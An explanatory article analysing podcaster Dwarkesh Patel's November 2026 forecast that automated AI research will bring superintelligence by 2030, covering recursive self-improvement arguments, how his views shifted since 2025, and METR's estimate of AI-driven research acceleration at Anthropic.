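# Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 forecast that automated AI research will bring superintelligence by 2030

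## What Patel predicted in November 2026

In an essay of 13 November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicted that AI systems will soon do AI research as well as the best human researchers. Patel expects this to speed up progress so much that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He starts from mathematics, where in about three years AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems, and thinks AI research is next.

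Patel is a podcaster, not an AI researcher. He studied computer science, started his podcast in 2020 and has since interviewed many of the people who build or fund AI, including Ilya Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy and Mark Zuckerberg. *Dwarkesh Patel* (Triggernometry, 2026), a May profile by a British interview show, introduced him as "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster". It gave as a second reason to listen that he does not make AI for a living and still counted as a sceptic at the time, expecting the big change to take five to ten years.

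Patel credits three people with help on significant parts of the research and writing: Max Farrens, the podcast's general manager; Gabe Fried; and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario. Larsen's involvement matters a little when comparing forecasts, because the group behind AI 2027 published its own shorter timelines the same week. On 24 November Patel and Farrens recorded an answer to critics, Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, which explains some parts of the argument more fully.

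### Recursive self-improvement and Good's argument of 1965

The mechanism behind the forecast is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at that research. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes AI progress much faster than before. It need not begin on a particular day, but in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of that month's forecasts, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds it useful to speak of a point where the loop has clearly begun in earnest. At the point he describes, humans are less and less involved in the research and each advance brings the next one sooner.

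Patel uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Some writers set a higher standard, requiring AI to be far better than those experts. Patel's standard is still very high, since no human comes close to matching the top expert in more than a field or two.

The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* traces the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent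 machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He also thought it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

Good began with a machine that beats people at everything, including designing machines. Patel instead begins with AI that is very good at AI research but still worse than people at most other things, and he expects that research to produce general ability later. This makes his forecast more concrete, because the starting point resembles systems that already exist. But Patel also has to show that skill in one field leads to skill in all the others, which Good did not have to do.

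### The two dated claims

The essay contains two separate predictions with separate dates.

- **AI as good as the best humans at AI research.** Patel puts this "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". Counting from the day of publication, that means late 2028, or possibly early 2027.
- **AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field.** Patel expects this soon after the automation of AI research, "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year", so plausibly in 2027.

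Other forecasters make a similar distinction. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses the term "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) for AI that can take over AI research from the best humans, and "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) for AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Mowshowitz expects an SAR to lead quickly to a TED-AI, because its owners can use it to build better AI. But this is a prediction, and the definition of an SAR allows for a world in which AI runs the research at every leading lab while surgeons, judges and film editors remain better than any machine at their own jobs.

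In the reply to critics, Patel adds a stage between the two milestones. Within a year of a sufficiently good research system ("GPT-7 or GPT-8 or whatever it ends up being"), he expects systems that are generally capable in the way people are, and that are on track to overtake people at everything. If AI matches the best researchers only in late 2028, a year of compressed progress would end in late 2029, leaving little time before 2030 for those systems to become superintelligent.

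Patel states both claims without percentages, and it isn't clear how much uncertainty "possibly" and "plausibly" express. "By 2030" could mean that Patel finds superintelligence slightly more likely than not by then, or nearly certain. If 2030 passes without superintelligence, the second forecast will have been much more wrong than the first. Two of Patel's guests gave percentages in a debate two weeks later (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Ege Erdil put the probability of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

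Both of Patel's dates concern what AI will be able to do, not changes in the economy or daily life. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three beliefs that people often hold together: that recursive self-improvement is near, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Patel's dated claims cover only the first two. Someone could accept both and still think that hospitals, courts and factories will take decades to change.

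### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the case for the forecast looks like this:

1. AI already speeds up AI research.
2. AI has become very strong at well-scoped mathematics, that is, at problems with a clear goal and a clear test of success.
3. AI research resembles that kind of mathematics.
4. Automating AI research would compress years of progress into one.
5. The systems that come out of that year would be strong in every field.

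The steps in Patel's argument are different kinds of claims, and any one could be false even if the others are true. The speed-up and the mathematics are claims about the present, which people can check now. The resemblance between the two kinds of research is an analogy. The compressed year and the spread to every field are predictions about something nobody has seen yet.

Patel opens with evidence from inside the AI companies, such as a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks is twice as fast as a year ago. This evidence is best read as a sign that the loop of AI speeding up AI research has started. The later steps of his forecast do not strictly depend on it, because even if today's coding agents save researchers no time, a system released next year might still automate their work.

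The opposite case, in which the speed-up is real but little follows from it, is probably more important. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) takes roughly this position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at engineering programs that run across many processors, and agrees that this will make experiments much easier. But he does not think it will make the models "dramatically different in nature". On this view, progress would be limited by a shortage of good ideas rather than by engineering.

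The mathematics is the hardest step to dispute, because mathematicians (and increasingly computers) can check a proof line by line. It is less clear how broad AI's mathematical ability is. Patel concedes that progress has leaned towards work that is easy to check, such as finding counterexamples, and away from inventing theories. He uses mathematics as a preview of other fields, which could mislead in either direction. If AI is strong only where somebody else has already posed a sharp question, its success in mathematics has narrower implications for other fields than it first appears. And AI might have learned to do AI research even if it had stayed poor at mathematics.

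Patel argues that an AI that could only work through well-defined problems, with great persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, would be more useful to an AI company than to a mathematics department. Mathematicians solve problems largely to gain understanding, and a concept such as group theory is worth more to them than the answer to any one puzzle. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or the resulting model smarter, and Patel thinks the last decade and a half of deep learning has not needed much new theory.

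The analogy could fail even if AI is superb at mathematics. A correct proof settles its question and is usually easy to check. An experiment in AI research uses up compute (the computing power for training models, running them and testing ideas) and produces a score on a proxy for general intelligence. If the proxy is poor, an AI researcher could raise the score for months without making anything smarter, though Patel believes good proxies exist.

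Patel says in the reply that if AI matched the best human researchers, one year would bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and GPT-6, its model of 2026. The old argument about Good's "unquestionably" bears on this claim.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, boils that argument down to one quantity, the return on reinvested intelligence, and explains it with a nuclear reactor. In a reactor each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. Call the average number of new neutrons per old one *k*. Above 1 the reaction grows, and below 1 it dies out. For AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes three cases:

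- *k* below 1, the "fizzle". Many search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so an effort of size *w* returns only about log(*w*). Adding the gain back to the effort gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly any more. With *w* at one million and natural logarithms, the first return is about 13.8, and reinvesting it adds roughly 0.00001.
- *k* slightly above 1, the "combustion". AI does a growing share of the world's mental work and growth picks up gradually, on a timescale that gives people some chance to react.
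- *k* far above 1, the "explosion". People have never been able to spend their discoveries on bigger or faster brains for themselves. An AI can do the equivalent, so its growth curve could be far steeper than the human one.

Patel's forecast doesn't require a full explosion. If each gain is a fixed fraction *k* of the one before, the gains shrink but still add up to 1/(1 − *k*) times the first. At *k* = 0.9, the total is ten times the original improvement, which might well be enough for a year of very large progress.

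But *k* doesn't measure how long each round takes, which matters just as much for a forecast with dates. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first human-made reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. It ran at a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it depended on a small share of neutrons that come out late. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The AI equivalent of a late neutron is anything the next round has to wait for, such as an experiment, a long training run or a new chip factory. So even if AI matched the best researchers and each improvement led to a larger one, the progress Patel expects in one year could still take many.

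Patel accepts that current AI is narrow. In the reply, he says GPT-6 can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but it can't be his video editor. Yet GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything. Patel argues that if research done by AI produces another jump of that size, the resulting AI should again be better at basically everything, and this time good enough to be general in the way people are.

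This prediction could fail even after a year of very rapid progress in automated research. AI might improve quickly in fields where a computer can score the answer, but slowly in jobs where skill comes from months of experience with particular people and places. The research systems would then keep getting better at building research systems, while the best human experts in many fields would still outperform AI.

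All five steps happening is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33%. At 95% each, the total is about 77%. Neither number is the probability of superintelligence by 2030, which AI might reach another way, such as through human researchers with much more compute.

None of the five steps contains a date either, and all of them could be true even if AI didn't match the best researchers until 2035. Patel bases his timing heavily on how quickly AI advanced in mathematics and on three months of arguing the question with other people. Before those three months, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

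## How Patel's forecast changed between 2025 and 2026

For most of 2025 Patel argued that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the work people do) was further away than many AI researchers thought. His main reason was that language models don't learn from experience. He made the case most fully on 2 June 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*.

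### Continual learning and the forecasts of 2025

By then Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce the podcast. He asked them to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and draft essays. These are all short, self-contained text tasks, and he rated the models' work five out of ten. It stayed at that level, while his human editors had become very good over time by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked.

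The missing ability is continual learning, which means learning from experience on the job and retaining what was learned. Patel compared its absence to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but writing better notes is all a user can do to teach a model.

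Patel considered the obvious ways around the problem. Models do learn within a session, and their suggestions improved after he rewrote a few bad paragraphs, but they lost what they had learned when the session ended. Much longer sessions would be expensive because doubling the text a model can hold in view takes about four times the computing, as Patel explained in a July interview, *Dwarkesh Patel: The Scaling Era of AI is Here* (Limitless, 2025). Written summaries lose too much information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because its summary left out the reason for it. Companies could also train a model further with reinforcement learning, in which it practises a task and gets a reward for success, but they would need to build a separate practice environment for each small part of an editor's job.

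Patel's June essay therefore put the effect of a complete halt in AI progress at less than a quarter of white-collar employment. It also gave two dates on which he would take an even bet:

- By 2028, AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for invoices.
- By 2032, AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work.

These were middle estimates in a very wide range, and Patel called superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". He thought AGI would come "this decade or bust", because the compute used to train the best models was growing more than fourfold a year and couldn't keep growing that fast past 2030. After that, AGI would be less likely to arrive in any given year.

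In the July interview, a host quoted a longer forecast from Patel's book *The Scaling Era*, a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In the same conversation, Patel spoke of "seven years to AGI", which fits with 2032. The two forecasts may differ less than they seem to. If both were about the same milestone, the probability would rise by ten percentage points between 2032 and 2040, the kind of slow tail that "this decade or bust" implies. Patel explained the 60% partly by saying that things tend to take longer than people think. Models had also passed the Turing test and learned to reason without becoming AGI, and he suspected that solving continual learning would reveal another missing ability.

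By December 2025 he was no more optimistic. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he defined AGI as being able to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and expected it "in the next decade or two". He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers and Excel, which Patel took as a sign that the companies didn't expect models to learn like people any time soon.

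He illustrated the point with a dinner conversation in which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed why people are useful, and that nobody would pay for a training pipeline suited to how one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small task.

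In the December essay, Patel also rejected an argument he would largely adopt eleven months later, that companies should first use laborious training to build a superhuman AI researcher and then have a million copies of it work out how AI can learn from experience. He compared this to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. People had been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he thought it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic learning abilities would discover it.

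Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, had used that argument in his reply to the June essay. He agreed with most of the essay, but gave a 50% chance of continual learning by the end of 2028. Once AI could write software better than any person, he expected research on algorithms to speed up, so that a discovery that had seemed due in 2032 would come within the same year. In another reply, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shared Patel's rough date of 2032 but thought AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job. Patel's November 2026 forecast relies on much the same order of events.

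### The interviews before the change

Patel still counted as a sceptic in May 2026, but in the podcast episodes that followed he softened his position on some points but not others.

In *Grant Sanderson* (2026), a Dwarkesh Podcast episode released on 30 June, Patel talked to the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Three years earlier, Patel had asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson had said it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now conceded that Sanderson was right. Patel then asked whether AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

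Sanderson thought it depended on the kind of proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open, might come from connecting two well-developed fields. A model that knows every field would be well suited to finding such a connection, but its success would be little evidence of its ability to do office work, because a job like video editing doesn't depend on connections of that kind. The proof might instead require a new body of theory, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. Sanderson would be surprised if an AI that could build such a theory had no wider effect on the economy.

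Patel admitted that he was "totally moving the goalpost". He used to ask why models couldn't connect ideas from different fields, and now that they had started to, he was asking for new questions and new concepts. His reason was that nobody can quickly check whether a concept is good. Évariste Galois developed the beginnings of group theory as a teenager, and mathematicians of the time rejected his papers. The theory's value took about a century to become clear, which is too long for a training method that rewards quick, checkable success.

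The period in which Patel says he changed his mind began around mid-August. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), released on 11 August, Patel opened by saying he had historically been "quite skeptical" of recursive self-improvement. He then split Greenblatt's case into much the same steps that his own essay later used.

Greenblatt's median estimate was four or five years of progress in a single year. He expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats everyone at every job around 2033. He also said companies could train an AI researcher by giving a model a small amount of computing power, such as eight chips, and rewarding it for training a system the size of GPT-2 faster or better. They could use thousands of variations of this task, and he expected the skill to carry over to larger-scale research fairly well, though not perfectly.

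Patel found this easier to believe because of mathematics, which he called "a huge intuition pump". He still had doubts:

- **New theory.** AI hadn't produced anything like group theory, and AI research sometimes needs ideas of that sort. His example was scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and the compute and data that go into it. Greenblatt replied that people can explain scaling laws in minutes, and that machine learning is a much shallower field than mathematics.
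- **Easy discoveries running out.** Patel worried that by 2030 researchers would have made most of them, leaving problems as hard as those in modern mathematics. Greenblatt accepted that this could happen, but thought practical judgement about experiments was more likely to hold AI back than a lack of deep insight.
- **The record so far.** If intelligence is what produces breakthroughs, Patel asked, why had so many of them arrived only once companies had enormous amounts of compute?

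In *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Mowshowitz thought he was watching Patel realise that he had to update. On Mowshowitz's reading, Patel believed that AI learns a task only from many checkable examples of it, so one can predict AI's effects by asking which tasks have such examples. Mowshowitz thinks this is the wrong question even for current models. But Patel could keep this belief and still change his forecast, because if AI research has plenty of checkable examples, AI will learn to do it.

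In September's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers to imagine a 2036 without superintelligence and give the most likely technical reason for it. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, described models that excel at everything people turn into a test but never generalise beyond it, with continual learning still unsolved. He called this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. His answer is notable because Patel's December essay had quoted him on how much benchmark progress depends on paying experts to write practice questions.

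John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after about a month. A model may write far more code than a person, but this doesn't make researchers a hundred times more productive, because the tasks it still does badly slow them down. Nobody knows how many more of these cycles there will be. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, wondered how far the current recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. All three were answering a hypothetical question, so their answers aren't forecasts. Schulman's answer is the closest to what Patel had been saying in 2025.

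A week later Patel interviewed Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on systems of many agents. OpenAI had just solved a Millennium Prize problem with 10,000 agents, which used 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) in 88 hours. Patel (2026) calculated in *Noam Brown* that one person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to get through that many tokens, assuming about 260 tokens a minute. He was "shocked by the scale of cognitive effort" and surprised that the agents hadn't lost more by working in parallel. Brown said that splitting up the work is less efficient than one long train of thought because no single agent has all the context. He also said that the science of running so many agents together is still poor.

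The result is relevant to the December objection about children, who can learn from a handful of attempts. An AI system that can put 4,000 years of thought into a problem in under four days may not need to learn from so few, as long as it can tell which attempts have worked.

It is unclear which of these conversations mattered most to Patel. Mowshowitz, writing about November's revised forecasts in general, thought many of them were months overdue.

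### What changed and what stayed the same

Patel still argues that weak learning makes models less productive. In the November reply he points out that he has been making this argument for a year and a half, and he says it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem while Patel still needs a video editor, which answers the question he put to Sanderson in June.

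In 2025 Patel thought AI would have to learn continually, as people do, before it could do AI research, and that human researchers would need years to make this possible. In his 2026 forecast, he expects AI to become an excellent researcher without continual learning and then to produce generally capable systems.

This is consistent if AI research depends less on continual learning than other jobs do, and there are reasons to think it does. An editor learns what one host and one audience like from feedback that is vague and often late, whereas many AI experiments return a number, and a model can practise on small versions of them. The biologist's laboratory couldn't justify a training pipeline for its own slides, but an AI company can spend enormous sums on training for this one job because every copy of the model can then do it. Researchers can also score learning itself, and Patel suggests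 doing so by measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. An automated researcher that is poor at continual learning could therefore still test which designs are better at it.

The weak point in Patel's 2026 argument is research judgement. Human researchers develop much of their sense of which experiments are worth running over years of running them, and Greenblatt says current models lack this sense. If models don't learn it from practice on small experiments, then AI research is more like video editing than Patel now thinks, and his 2025 argument applies to it as well.

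Measuring how far the forecast moved is harder than it sounds, because Patel's dates refer to different milestones.

| When Patel held the view | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Learning on the job like a person, in any white-collar work | Even odds by 2032 |
| 2025 (book) | AGI | 60% by 2040 |
| December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps 5 to 10 more years |
| December 2025 | Automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs | "in the next decade or two" |
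| Early 2026, as recalled in November | Superintelligence | "at least the better part of a decade" |
| November 2026 | Matching the best human AI researchers | Months to a couple of years |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030, possibly 2027 |

Full automation, when machines do every kind of work, is a further milestone. Ege Erdil's median forecast for it is 2040.

Only the two superintelligence rows are directly comparable, and the earlier one is Patel's later recollection, not a forecast he published at the time. If "the better part of a decade" means six to nine years, his earlier estimate was 2032–2035 at the earliest, so his date is now at least two to five years earlier. The December forecast suggests a bigger change. Patel then expected AI to be able to do 95% of knowledge-work jobs by around 2035 to 2045. An AI that matches the best experts in every field should also be able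 to do those jobs, and he now expects one by 2030, five to fifteen years sooner.

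## Anthropic and OpenAI: is AI already speeding up AI research?

Patel's argument starts with the claim that AI already speeds up AI research, and this step has the most direct evidence. He cites three findings from inside the leading companies. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. OpenAI published how heavily its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. Anthropic published the share of its research that its model Claude "leads". Only METR's estimate measures progress, since the other two measure how much the companies use AI.

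### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their conclusions a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures. The team was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

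Anthropic showed METR the benchmark scores of unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up work, and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR called this access "unprecedented", in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or the unreleased models themselves, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes.

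METR concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considers this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Most of the public support for this conclusion comes from one index. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. A combined index helps because any single test eventually becomes too easy to separate better models from worse ones. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. If the rate had gone from 10 points a year to 19 (invented numbers), the acceleration factor would be 1.9.

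METR's actual estimate is also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic progressed about as much in one year as it previously did in two. The interval understates the uncertainty, because METR's other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR considered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.9 could still be about right for Anthropic.

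The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks that reading no longer holds once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in a document accompanying an earlier model, and then at about 1.7 in another document. Mowshowitz attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to the newer internal models. Outsiders can't test those models, so they have to trust Anthropic's scores and METR's interpretation of them.

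METR doesn't seem to have set out to find a large speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says it is substantially uncertain about this. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

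An acceleration factor of 1.9 means that progress is 0.9 above the old rate. If AI supplies 80% of the extra, it supplies 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation for METR's other figures gives:

| METR's estimate | Total acceleration | From AI alone, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Low end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| High end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 2.4 |
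| Lowest result from other analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Highest result from other analyses | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.3 |

This assumes the causes add together. If they multiply instead, AI's part is 1.9 to the power 0.8, which is still about 1.7. But the 80% is AI's current share, which was probably smaller at the start of the period, so the average for the year may be somewhat lower than these numbers.

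Patel expects AI research to eventually make six years of progress in one, an acceleration factor of about six. Even the highest number in the table is far below that. METR's estimate shows at most that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't clearly describe some redactions without revealing what they covered.

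The missing evidence bears directly on the 80%. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

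Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A reader who saw all the evidence might therefore arrive at a higher or lower number.

#### How Patel summarises it

Patel writes that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and found progress on well-scoped tasks to be "2x what it was a year ago". He keeps the most important qualification, which is that the finding covers only well-scoped tasks. He also quotes METR's judgement that a "majority of this acceleration today" is likely due to Anthropic's use of AI.

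Patel's wording implies a comparison with a single moment a year ago, which is slightly different from METR's baseline, the nineteen months before October 2025. If progress was already speeding up by the end of those nineteen months, the rate a year ago was above the average for the period, and the increase since then is less than twofold. Patel also gives a single number where METR gave a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, and his summary doesn't mention the redactions. These differences don't reverse METR's conclusion, but Patel makes it sound more settled than METR does.

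### How much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be

If AI is doubling the overall rate of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than two. Cotra explained why the day after METR's report came out:

1. A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and on how well its algorithms use that compute. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose algorithms normally account for half of all progress. To double the total, they would have to improve three times as fast. If they normally account for two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is also 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
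2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace, and Cotra arrives at a labour speed-up of perhaps ten.

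A factor of ten here means that each researcher works ten times as fast. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because people in a large team duplicate each other's work and wait for each other.

Cotra finds that a speed-up of ten "lines up surprisingly well" with what Anthropic's staff report. In October 2026, they estimated their own speed-up at about twelve. But these reports come from informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji. METR treated them as very loose evidence, according to *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

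Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted the argument. In an earlier explainer, he calculated that a sevenfold speed-up in labour was enough for AI to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He later decided that a sevenfold speed-up was implausible because of what it implied Anthropic should be willing to give up to keep its best models.

Tadepalli's calculation uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Multiplying labour by seven multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Cutting research compute to 9% of its present level multiplies progress by 0.09^0.45, or about 0.34, which cancels out the gain almost exactly. So if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its best models. By a similar calculation, it should prefer firing 98% of its researchers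 to losing those models. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

OpenAI asked its own researchers how much compute or headcount they would give up to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. In Greenblatt's model, this implies that the newer AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger, but not very much larger.

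The results of the two kinds of survey differ by almost a factor of ten, and neither kind is reliable. People tend to remember the tasks where AI helped most. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. He doesn't get that fivefold speed-up in most of his work. He also suspects the wording inflates the answers, since someone who reports being twelve times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

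OpenAI's question has problems too. GPT-5.2 was already useful for research, so the answers leave out whatever help it gave. Few people know what they could achieve with 30% less compute, and answers from OpenAI may not apply to Anthropic. I expect the true value to be between 1.3 and 12, a range too wide to confirm or refute METR's 80%.

### Compute for experiments as a rival explanation

If AI has made researchers only modestly faster, something else must explain much of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks it is experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas before a full training run. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

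Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experimental compute and argues from incentives instead. When researchers produce more ideas and code them faster, more good experiments are waiting to run, so each extra chip becomes more valuable. He writes that it would be "crazy" for a company whose researchers became drastically more productive not to give them more compute than planned.

He developed the argument six days later in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), assuming that Anthropic increases research compute in proportion to the help its researchers get from AI. If AI doubled the researchers' effective labour and compute stayed the same, software progress would speed up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If Anthropic also doubled research compute, progress would double. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that doubling and compute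 for 45%.

Splitting METR's 80% in this way attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% still due to other causes. AI alone would then make Anthropic's progress about 1.4 times as fast, instead of 1.7. The ends of METR's interval would give speedups of 1.2 and 1.8 times.

The weakest assumption is that extra compute always costs the same. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them away from training and paying customers, and either could quickly become very expensive. It would then add less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, Tadepalli responds that AI would keep 80% of the credit only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment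 after a full year. He finds the second hard to believe of a company that constantly thinks about how to divide up its compute.

"Due to AI" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused the acceleration from that compute too. On this reading, METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both be correct, because METR would be counting AI's direct and indirect effects and Tadepalli only the direct ones.

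The distinction still matters for Patel's forecast. A company can copy a better AI researcher almost at once, but it needs machines to run the copies. If nearly half of the gain depends on research compute growing in step, a sixfold acceleration would require an enormous amount of compute, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. According to Barlark, METR expected no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can simply buy more.

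Tadepalli also sees Google DeepMind's progress as evidence against a large AI effect. Many people, including him, had assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead because they had better internal models for doing research. Google then caught up on public benchmarks, although its own results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Tadepalli concedes that Google may still be behind on internal models. It may also have caught up because it had more resources, which would be compatible with AI speeding up research everywhere.

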